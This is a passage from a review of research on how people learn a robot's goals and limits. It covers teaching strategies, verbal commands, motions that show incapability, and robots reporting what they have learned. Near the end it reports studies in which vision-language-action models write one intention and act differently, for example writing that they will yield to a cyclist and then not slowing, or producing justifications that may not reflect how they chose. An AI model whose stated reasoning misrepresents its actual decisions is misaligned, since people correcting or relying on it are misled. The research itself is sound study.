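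The robot should also reveal the better action early. Over ten rounds, waiting until the fifth to reveal it gives 20 + 0 + 40 = 60 points instead of 72. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove a related result for a person who starts knowing none of the payoffs. If the robot can tell what the person has learned, it should never teach one action and then a better one, because the better one would have been worth more if taught first. This makes the robot's best policy quick to compute. If the robot can't tell what the person has learned, the number of cases it has to consider triples with each additional action it could take.

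### The bottle that was too heavy

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model on 60 people, who each cleared a table with a real robot three times. The person put cups into a blue bin and could also move the bins or empty a bottle of water. The robot put bottles into a red bin.

People started without knowing two things about the robot. It didn't know where a green bin was, so if it reached for the nearer bottle it could push the green bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table, cups and all. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle while it was full. The payoffs were the number of objects in the bins at the end of each round:

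| Robot's choice | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If people learn from one failure, trying for both bottles every time earns 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 over three rounds. Picking up only the nearer bottle earns 7, and doing nothing earns 6.

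Some people worked with a robot that used this new model, and it went for both bottles from the start. Others worked with a robot whose model assumed that people learn either everything or nothing. That robot picked up the nearer bottle first, because failing that way would lose less, and then went for both. Its model predicted that people who had seen the bin fall would have worked out that the other bottle was too heavy. In the version of the experiment where the robot could not check this, six of ten people had not worked it out and left the bottle full. The robot with the new model earned 42 per cent more in that version, and 52 per cent more in a version where the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next (p < 0.001 for the two versions together).

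Most people who saw one of the robot's limits didn't learn about the other from it. What people learn by working with the robot, like what they learn by watching it, depends on which situations come up.

Even people who did the right thing may not have known why it was right. Of the four who emptied the bottle after seeing only the bin fall, two said they did so because "there was enough time to empty the bottle". Three of the 11 people in the corresponding group with the other robot gave the same reason for emptying it in the first round, before the robot had failed at anything. Someone who empties the bottle only because they have time might stop when they are busy.

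In that group, 73 per cent gave the best response in the second round, fewer than the 90 per cent the researchers had assumed. This figure may include the three people who had emptied the bottle from the start. Everyone had learned the best response by the third round. But when the robot failed to lift the bottle, the experimenter told them that its motors had exceeded their torque limits and explained how torque depends on distance and force. People might have learned less if they had only seen the arm stop moving.

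### Being told which way to turn

A robot could avoid the bad round by stating its objective. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested this using a task in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensors can then detect the exit. The 151 participants worked online, clicking to rotate the table and watching videos of the result. The table's starting angle made the worse direction look quicker. If the person and the robot tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move.

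The robot estimated each person's *adaptability*, the probability that they would switch direction after such a disagreement. In one version, it also estimated their *compliance*, the probability that they would switch after a spoken command. A person who switches after four disagreements has an adaptability of about 1/4. If someone seemed unlikely to switch, the robot turned the table their way to keep their trust.

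| What the robot could do besides turning the table | People who switched to the better direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than either alternative. The difference between 60 and 79 per cent was not significant. Some people in the command group gave way after one silent disagreement, so they never heard a command.

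Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the sentence in the second row as explaining the robot's action, but the only reason it gives is the robot's confidence. It doesn't mention the door or the sensors, and people couldn't check whether it was true. One participant commented, "he thinks that he knows better than me." In a follow-up that removed "I think", the share who switched rose to 90 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers suggest that the robot might do better by explaining that its forward camera can't see the door. Their experiment shows that a command persuades people better than a claim to know best, but they didn't test a real reason, such as the one the Sudoku robot gave when it named the relevant rule.

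The evidence on trust is also weaker than the researchers' conclusion implies. Trust ratings after the robot gave commands were statistically equivalent to ratings of the silent robot. The researchers conclude that the robot that claimed to know best failed to keep people's trust, but the test only failed to establish that its ratings were equivalent to the silent robot's, which doesn't show that they were lower.

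Nobody tested whether the people who switched to the robot's way knew why it was better. In the command group, one person guessed correctly that "it wanted to see the doorway". Another thought moving was easier for the human than for the robot. Both explanations fit the command, but only the first would help someone decide how to carry a table out of a different room.

### Showing what the arm can't do

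A robot's movement can also show people what it can't do before that limit causes a serious failure. When a robot arm reaches for a cup that is too heavy and then stops, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do or what went wrong. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) generate motions that show both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

One method keeps the robot's hand where it got stuck and uses the rest of its body to imitate the movement the hand would have made. When the robot can't lift a cup, its elbow rises while its hand stays in place, so it looks as if it is straining to lift. When it can't move a shelf, its body moves towards the shelf.

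To find these motions, the algorithm scores the movements of the elbow, shoulder and base. Leaving out a factor that is the same for all three, each one's score is:

distance moved × (cos θ)^k

Here θ is the angle between that movement and the one the hand would have made. The algorithm searches for the smooth, collision-free motion with the highest total score. The exponent k sets how much direction matters, and a low k can produce large gestures that point the wrong way. Suppose the elbow could move either 10 cm in the right direction or 20 cm at 60 degrees to it. With k = 1, both options score 10. With k = 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used in their experiments, the larger movement scores only 2.5.

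In two preliminary studies of 60 people each, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three attempts rather than one. The main study used 120 people and five tasks: lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, and pushing an immovable shelf forwards or sideways. Half the participants watched videos of the new motions, and the rest saw the existing method, in which the robot repeated its failed approach.

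Ninety-five per cent of people who saw the new motions picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. The improvement was largest for the pushing tasks, because a hand resting against a shelf is more ambiguous than a hand reaching for a cup, which already suggests lifting.

The cause was harder to recognise. People ranked five possible causes, and the correct one moved up from an average position of 3.02 to 1.98. Kwon and colleagues also counted it as reasonable to answer that the robot wasn't strong enough, because people can't tell a heavy cup from a weak arm by watching the motion. The wrong answers were that the robot had broken down, didn't know how to do the task, or was waiting for permission, and people who saw the new motions ranked these lower on average.

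This partly solves the problem of the robot that keeps driving round the same strip of ground, where its partner can't tell whether the cause is a physical limit or a rule. A robot that visibly struggles to cross the kerb is unlikely to be obeying a rule against crossing it. But Kwon and colleagues averaged the ratings of the wrong causes, so the results don't show how well people ruled out the possibility that the robot was waiting for permission.

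People also became more willing to help the robot and to work with it again. But they only watched videos, and nobody tested whether they would later hand it a lighter cup.

The method works only when the robot's hand gets stuck partway through a movement, so it can't show that the robot fails to grip or see something. Limits on vision are easy to miss because people may assume that a robot sees as widely as they do. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes displays that mark a robot's actual field of view and reports a study of them with 41 people. Such a display could have shown the people carrying the table what the robot's sensors missed.

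### Doing better without understanding more

In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people using a partly autonomous robotic hand cut their average completion time from 306 to 235 seconds over three trials. These times, like the team scores in the table-clearing pilot, don't show what people understood about the robot, although researchers often take improvement at a shared task as a sign of understanding.

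In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) had ten people use finger gestures to steer a robot arm past four points on a table. The researchers had changed how the arm responded so that it drifted in one direction. People learned to correct for the drift either by themselves or with help from the robot, which altered their commands to exaggerate the drift at first and so made it easier to learn. The researchers measured both performance and how well people thought they understood the robot.

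People's commands came significantly closer to ideal when the robot taught them this way (p = 0.001). Yet they didn't feel they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm's physical properties better (p = 0.299). They may have adjusted without noticing, as a driver does in a car that pulls to one side. But the experiment was small, each condition lasted only a few minutes, and people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable. Tian and colleagues can't observe understanding directly, so they treat better control as a sign of it. The study therefore can't show whether people gained control without gaining understanding.

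A more recent experiment did ask people to predict their partner's actions, though the partner was a simulated aircraft controlled by a program. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people search a map for targets with this partner. To identify a target's weapons, an aircraft had to fly within their range, and the program's aircraft could take more damage than the person's. Some people first read a six-page description of the program, some had a practice round with it, and the rest had neither. Everyone then played four rounds and answered three questions about what the program would do in a given situation.

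People who had read the description understood the program's design more accurately and found good strategies soonest, but they played too cautiously to score highly. People who had practised worked out much of the same information themselves. They took more risks and tried more ways of controlling the aircraft, but said they understood less well how the program worked.

The interviews suggest that some things are easier than others to learn by playing. Seven people who had read the description found it useful to know how the program made decisions, as did 16 from the other two groups. Nine readers but only four of the others found it useful to know the program's strengths and weaknesses. People may pick up a partner's habits from working with it but overlook what it can withstand. This is only a hint, because Bowers and colleagues asked people what they had found useful. The comparison also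 isn't a clean test of practice against reading, since even the group with no preparation had played four rounds with the program before the questions.

People may also draw different lessons from the same mistake. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants chose which part of a task to do and left the rest to an AI partner. When the AI made a poor decision, some chose roles that limited its options. Others kept relying on it because they thought it might have noticed something they had missed. Some deliberately picked roles that let them see what it did. This resembles the choice between using and revealing in the repeated game, except that here the person decides when to explore.

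Learning from experience can also be slow. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant whose accuracy differed between checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. As people saw its results, they adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would justify. For example, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, a typical person would lower it to about 70.

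People's estimates of the assistant's accuracy also carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People might similarly trust a robot too much when it first handles glass if it has been reliable with parcels. The study concerned accuracy rather than goals or physical limits, which people may learn faster because failures such as a dropped bin are easy to notice.

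### When the robot is learning too

A robot that is still learning poses a further difficulty, because its objective can change while the person working with it is trying to work it out. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a robot arm that people could push to correct its movements. One version treated each push as evidence about what the person wanted and updated its objective. People rated this version easier to work with and more collaborative than one that learned nothing from pushes, but not more predictable. Their comments suggest they found it hard to tell what the arm was doing while it learned.

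The robot's questions can also confuse people about what it has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) give the example of a robot putting away dishes. It has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them, so it shows its owner two movements and asks which is better. The question that would teach the robot the most might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The owner would wrongly conclude that the robot was still unsure about stacking.

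Habibian and colleagues have the robot choose questions that also show what it already knows. A robot that knows where the dishes go but not how high to carry them would offer two movements that both end in the right place and differ only in height. In their experiments, people learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen only to help it learn than from random ones. When questions were chosen for both purposes, the robot learned just as quickly, and people could see what it had learned.

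## A robot arm that reports what it has learned

Most of the robots described so far had a fixed, correct objective, and the person had to learn it. A robot that learns its objective from people may get it wrong. The person then has to find out what the robot has learned before they can correct it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. Afterwards the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. The person does care about the laptop, but their demonstrations look like those of someone who doesn't.

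### How the robot finds the gap

The robot assumes the usual reward function, with a weight θ on each feature φ. Merker and colleagues add a second number for each feature, β, which represents how carefully the person attended to it:

P(route | θ, β) ∝ e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

If the person ignored the laptop, its β is zero and its term disappears, whatever the weight θ is. The demonstrations therefore can't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

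Demonstrations can show that something is missing, because people who attend to a feature tend to handle it similarly each time. In a constructed example, the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees in five demonstrations, and the arm passes the laptop at 10, 45, 20, 60 and 35 centimetres. The variances are 0.3 and about 390, but comparing them directly would mean little because the units differ. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in both cases.

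Suppose a variance of 390 is four times as likely from simulated demonstrators who ignore the laptop as from those who attend to it. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 80 per cent probability that the person neglected the laptop. The robot makes this calculation for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. As with RARE, the number of possibilities doubles with each added feature, so a language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. If the model removes a feature that matters to the user, the robot will never ask about it.

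The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one, so that someone who concentrates on the laptop and lets the cup tilt doesn't teach it that spills matter less. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

### Showing against telling

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people who had moderate experience of operating robots and who guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. Everyone knew the four aims from the start: keep the mug upright, keep it low, keep it away from the laptop, and keep it away from people. In one task the robot had not learned about distance from people, and in the other it had not learned about the laptop. Each person tried three conditions. In one, the robot asked for help without guidance; in another,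 it first carried the mug the way it had learned to; and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations per task in each condition.

To measure reward recovery, the researchers had the robot learn a reward function from each person's demonstrations combined with a fixed initial set. They then used the true reward function to score the routes that the learned function ranked highest. They scaled the scores by the range of true rewards among the available routes, so a change of 0.01 is 1 per cent of that range.

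| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward score | Workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed what it had learned | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better reward recovery than either alternative (p < 0.001), and showing the learned behaviour was no better than giving no guidance (p = 0.966). Workload and preferences did not differ significantly.

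The apparent advantage of telling over showing depends on how the robot used the demonstrations. It applied the special β values only when it had named a feature, because only then did it know what people were supposed to focus on. When it learned from the same demonstrations without those values, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

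The demonstrations changed mostly in the features the robot had not named. In the task about distance from people, the spread in distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance. People had become less careful about the other aims, and a robot that didn't know why could easily misread this. Much of the benefit of naming a feature therefore came from letting the robot interpret the demonstrations correctly.

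People's reports are better evidence of what they understood. After the robot named a feature, they overwhelmingly said that they had emphasised it. After watching the robot, they often emphasised the wrong one, even though there were only four to choose from. The comparison is a little unfair, since it doesn't take much insight to report emphasising what you were just told to emphasise. Also, unlike the demonstrations in Lee's lessons, the route the robot showed people wasn't chosen to expose the mistake. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when it misdiagnoses itself.

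Naming the correct feature can still leave people unsure what the robot needs. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, and others kept the mug as far away as they could. The robot had named the feature without describing how it currently behaved around the laptop. People could see that behaviour by watching the robot move, and one person who preferred watching liked making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Merker and colleagues suggest combining the name with a picture of the intended behaviour, but haven't tested this.

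### Questions that show what the robot knows

Habibian and colleagues convey what the robot has learned through pairs of movements instead of words. Their robot chooses the question Q with the highest value of:

I(θ*; q | Q) + λ·b(z*)

The first term is how much the person's answer, q, is likely to reveal about their true preferences, θ*. The second is the probability a person would assign to z*, the true state of the robot's learning, after seeing its recent questions. When λ is zero, the robot optimizes only for gaining information, and when λ is very large, it optimizes only for revealing what it knows.

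The robot describes z* by the average and spread of each feature across the movements it might now make. The dish-stacking robot, which is unsure only about height, might have an average stacking distance of 0 with no spread, and an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. The model assumes people expect the robot's questions to have a similar average and spread. A question's fit is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the question's averages and spreads and those for z*.

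Suppose both movements in a question stack the dishes, one at a height of 0.2 and the other at 0.8. Their average and spread match the robot's knowledge exactly, so the fit is 1. If the higher movement instead leaves the dishes one unit from the stack, the two distances from the stack have an average and a spread of 0.5, and the fit drops to 0.61.

A question can also reveal a lot to the person without teaching the robot anything. If one movement starts high and ends low while the other does the opposite, the person can see that the robot is unsure about height. But both movements have the same average height, so the person's answer doesn't help the robot. As the robot learns more, each answer adds less information, and the second term has more influence on what the robot asks.

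In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned about three preferences. They correctly rated it as less sure of the preferences it hadn't learned (p < 0.001). The finding that purely informative questions reveal no more than random ones comes from simulated people. They interpreted the questions using the same model that the robot used to choose them, so the finding needed checking with real people.

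Habibian and colleagues did this in two small studies with a real arm. In the first, ten people answered eight questions in each of three tasks. They found questions that balanced both purposes easier to answer and more revealing than purely informative ones (p < 0.01 for both). Their ratings of the robot's final learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the two types of question. The statistics appear to treat repeated ratings from the same ten people as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

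The second study tested whether people could use what they had learned about the robot. Ten new people taught it to sort cups, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 purely informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of their preferences, but after 12 balanced questions, they recognised that it had learned where to put the cup but not which one to pick up.

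Participants also taught the arm to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People typically stopped after about six questions when the questions were balanced, but when the questions were informative, they answered all 12 without ever deciding the arm was ready.

Habibian and colleagues' participants learned from the robot's movements, whereas Merker and colleagues' participants often failed to. One likely reason is that a pair of movements can differ mainly in the feature the robot is unsure about, while with a single movement the person has to work out which part is wrong. Habibian and colleagues' participants also saw many more examples. But their robot was only ever uncertain. A robot that had confidently learned the wrong height would show two movements at that height. Nobody has tested whether people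 would notice the mistake or take the matching heights as a sign that the robot was ready.

### When there is no list of weights

Both methods need a list of features. Many newer robots instead use a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. It learns from recorded robot movements and has no readable list of features or weights. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey argues that people teach better when they know what the robot has learned, but acknowledges that even designers don't know what a neural network will learn.

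Some of these models write out their reasoning before they move. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a robot that writes notes such as "pick up the yellow tennis ball". The report argues that people can use these notes to predict the robot's next steps, but it offers only qualitative evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) also said the robot's explanations make its decisions more transparent. Even an accurate note conveys much less than a reward function, because it gives the next step but not the trade-offs behind it.

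*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which one model plans and talks to people while another moves the robot. The planning model can report which step it ordered. But if someone asks why the arm passed so close to the laptop, the planning model has to explain a movement that the other model produced.

Google DeepMind also introduced a test of whether the planning model asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is similar to naming a neglected feature, but it doesn't necessarily tell the person what the robot has misunderstood. The company has since released a more capable successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

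### Do the stated reasons match the actions?

A robot can write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of familiar tasks their model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In one example, the robot planned to pick up soup but grasped cream cheese. The researchers have the model propose several movements, simulate the results, and make only the movement that best matches the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8 per cent, and should also help onlookers use the plan to predict what the robot will do.

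Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch between text and movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model that handles objects in simulation. When its text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise barely moved. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because the arm may still have been approaching the object. The opposite movements are more worrying, because someone who read that the robot intended to release an object and reached for it could find the grip tightening. When the text stated an intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

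When Karnik and colleagues replaced the robot's reasoning with gibberish, it completed 90 of 100 trials, compared with 86 with its own reasoning, an insignificant difference. But the text can matter, even in this model. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the model wrong instructions in tasks where only language specified the goal, and found that correct reasoning text restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) finds that reasoning strongly influences a model's decision if the model uses the text to produce its action.

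Karnik and colleagues found a closer match in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. When they steered its reasoning towards more accurate statements, it wrote about braking more than twice as often in difficult scenes, and the car slowed down more. Its collision rate in those scenes fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent.

A model's actions can respond to its reasoning on average but contradict it in a particular case. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) added hazards to images of real roads. In a scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

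Foutter and colleagues also tested models on about 20,000 ordinary driving scenes from Germany. A model they had trained to choose accurate routes chose a route consistent with its stated justification 59 per cent of the time. When they also rewarded it for consistency, this rose to 71 per cent, but its routes became slightly less accurate. Another AI model judged the consistency, and in a separate check its judgements matched the human majority in about nine cases out of ten.

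Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the text describes how the model chose its action. Foutter and colleagues point out that the model could choose the action in some other way and write a plausible justification. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next movement, as long as the text is usually right. But a person trying to correct the robot needs to know the real cause, because otherwise they may fix something that had no effect on the movement.

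### What still works without a written reward function

The methods for explaining a robot differ in what they need:

| Method | What it needs | Use with a large learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of weights, simplified lists and score sheets | Features and weights | None, unless someone estimates the weights |
| Demonstrations chosen to narrow down the weights | Features, weights and a robot that acts optimally | The robot can still give demonstrations, but this method can't choose them |
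| Corrections that name a missing reward | A reward function divided into components | None, unless someone estimates the components |
| Naming a neglected feature | Features that someone can measure in people's demonstrations | Could find the feature, but not update its weight |
| Questions that reveal learning | Measurable features and a range of movements the robot might make | Could show the range, but choosing informative questions also needs a model of the person's preferences |
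| Written rules | Rules and a way to enforce them | Possible if a separate system enforces the rules |
| Examples the person requests, and practice with the robot | Behaviour only | Possible |

The methods in the last row are the easiest to transfer, but the person has to work out what the behaviour means. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study struggled with this even though they knew all four features that mattered. With a large learned model, there may be nobody who knows all the features that matter.

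Researchers could try to estimate a reward function from the robot's behaviour by running it in hundreds of scenes, recording how far it detours around laptops, people and spills, and fitting weights to the results. A partner could then read the weights or watch demonstrations chosen using them. But the weights would only summarise what the robot did in those scenes, and they would mislead the partner if the network was responding to something nobody had measured, such as the colour of the laptop.
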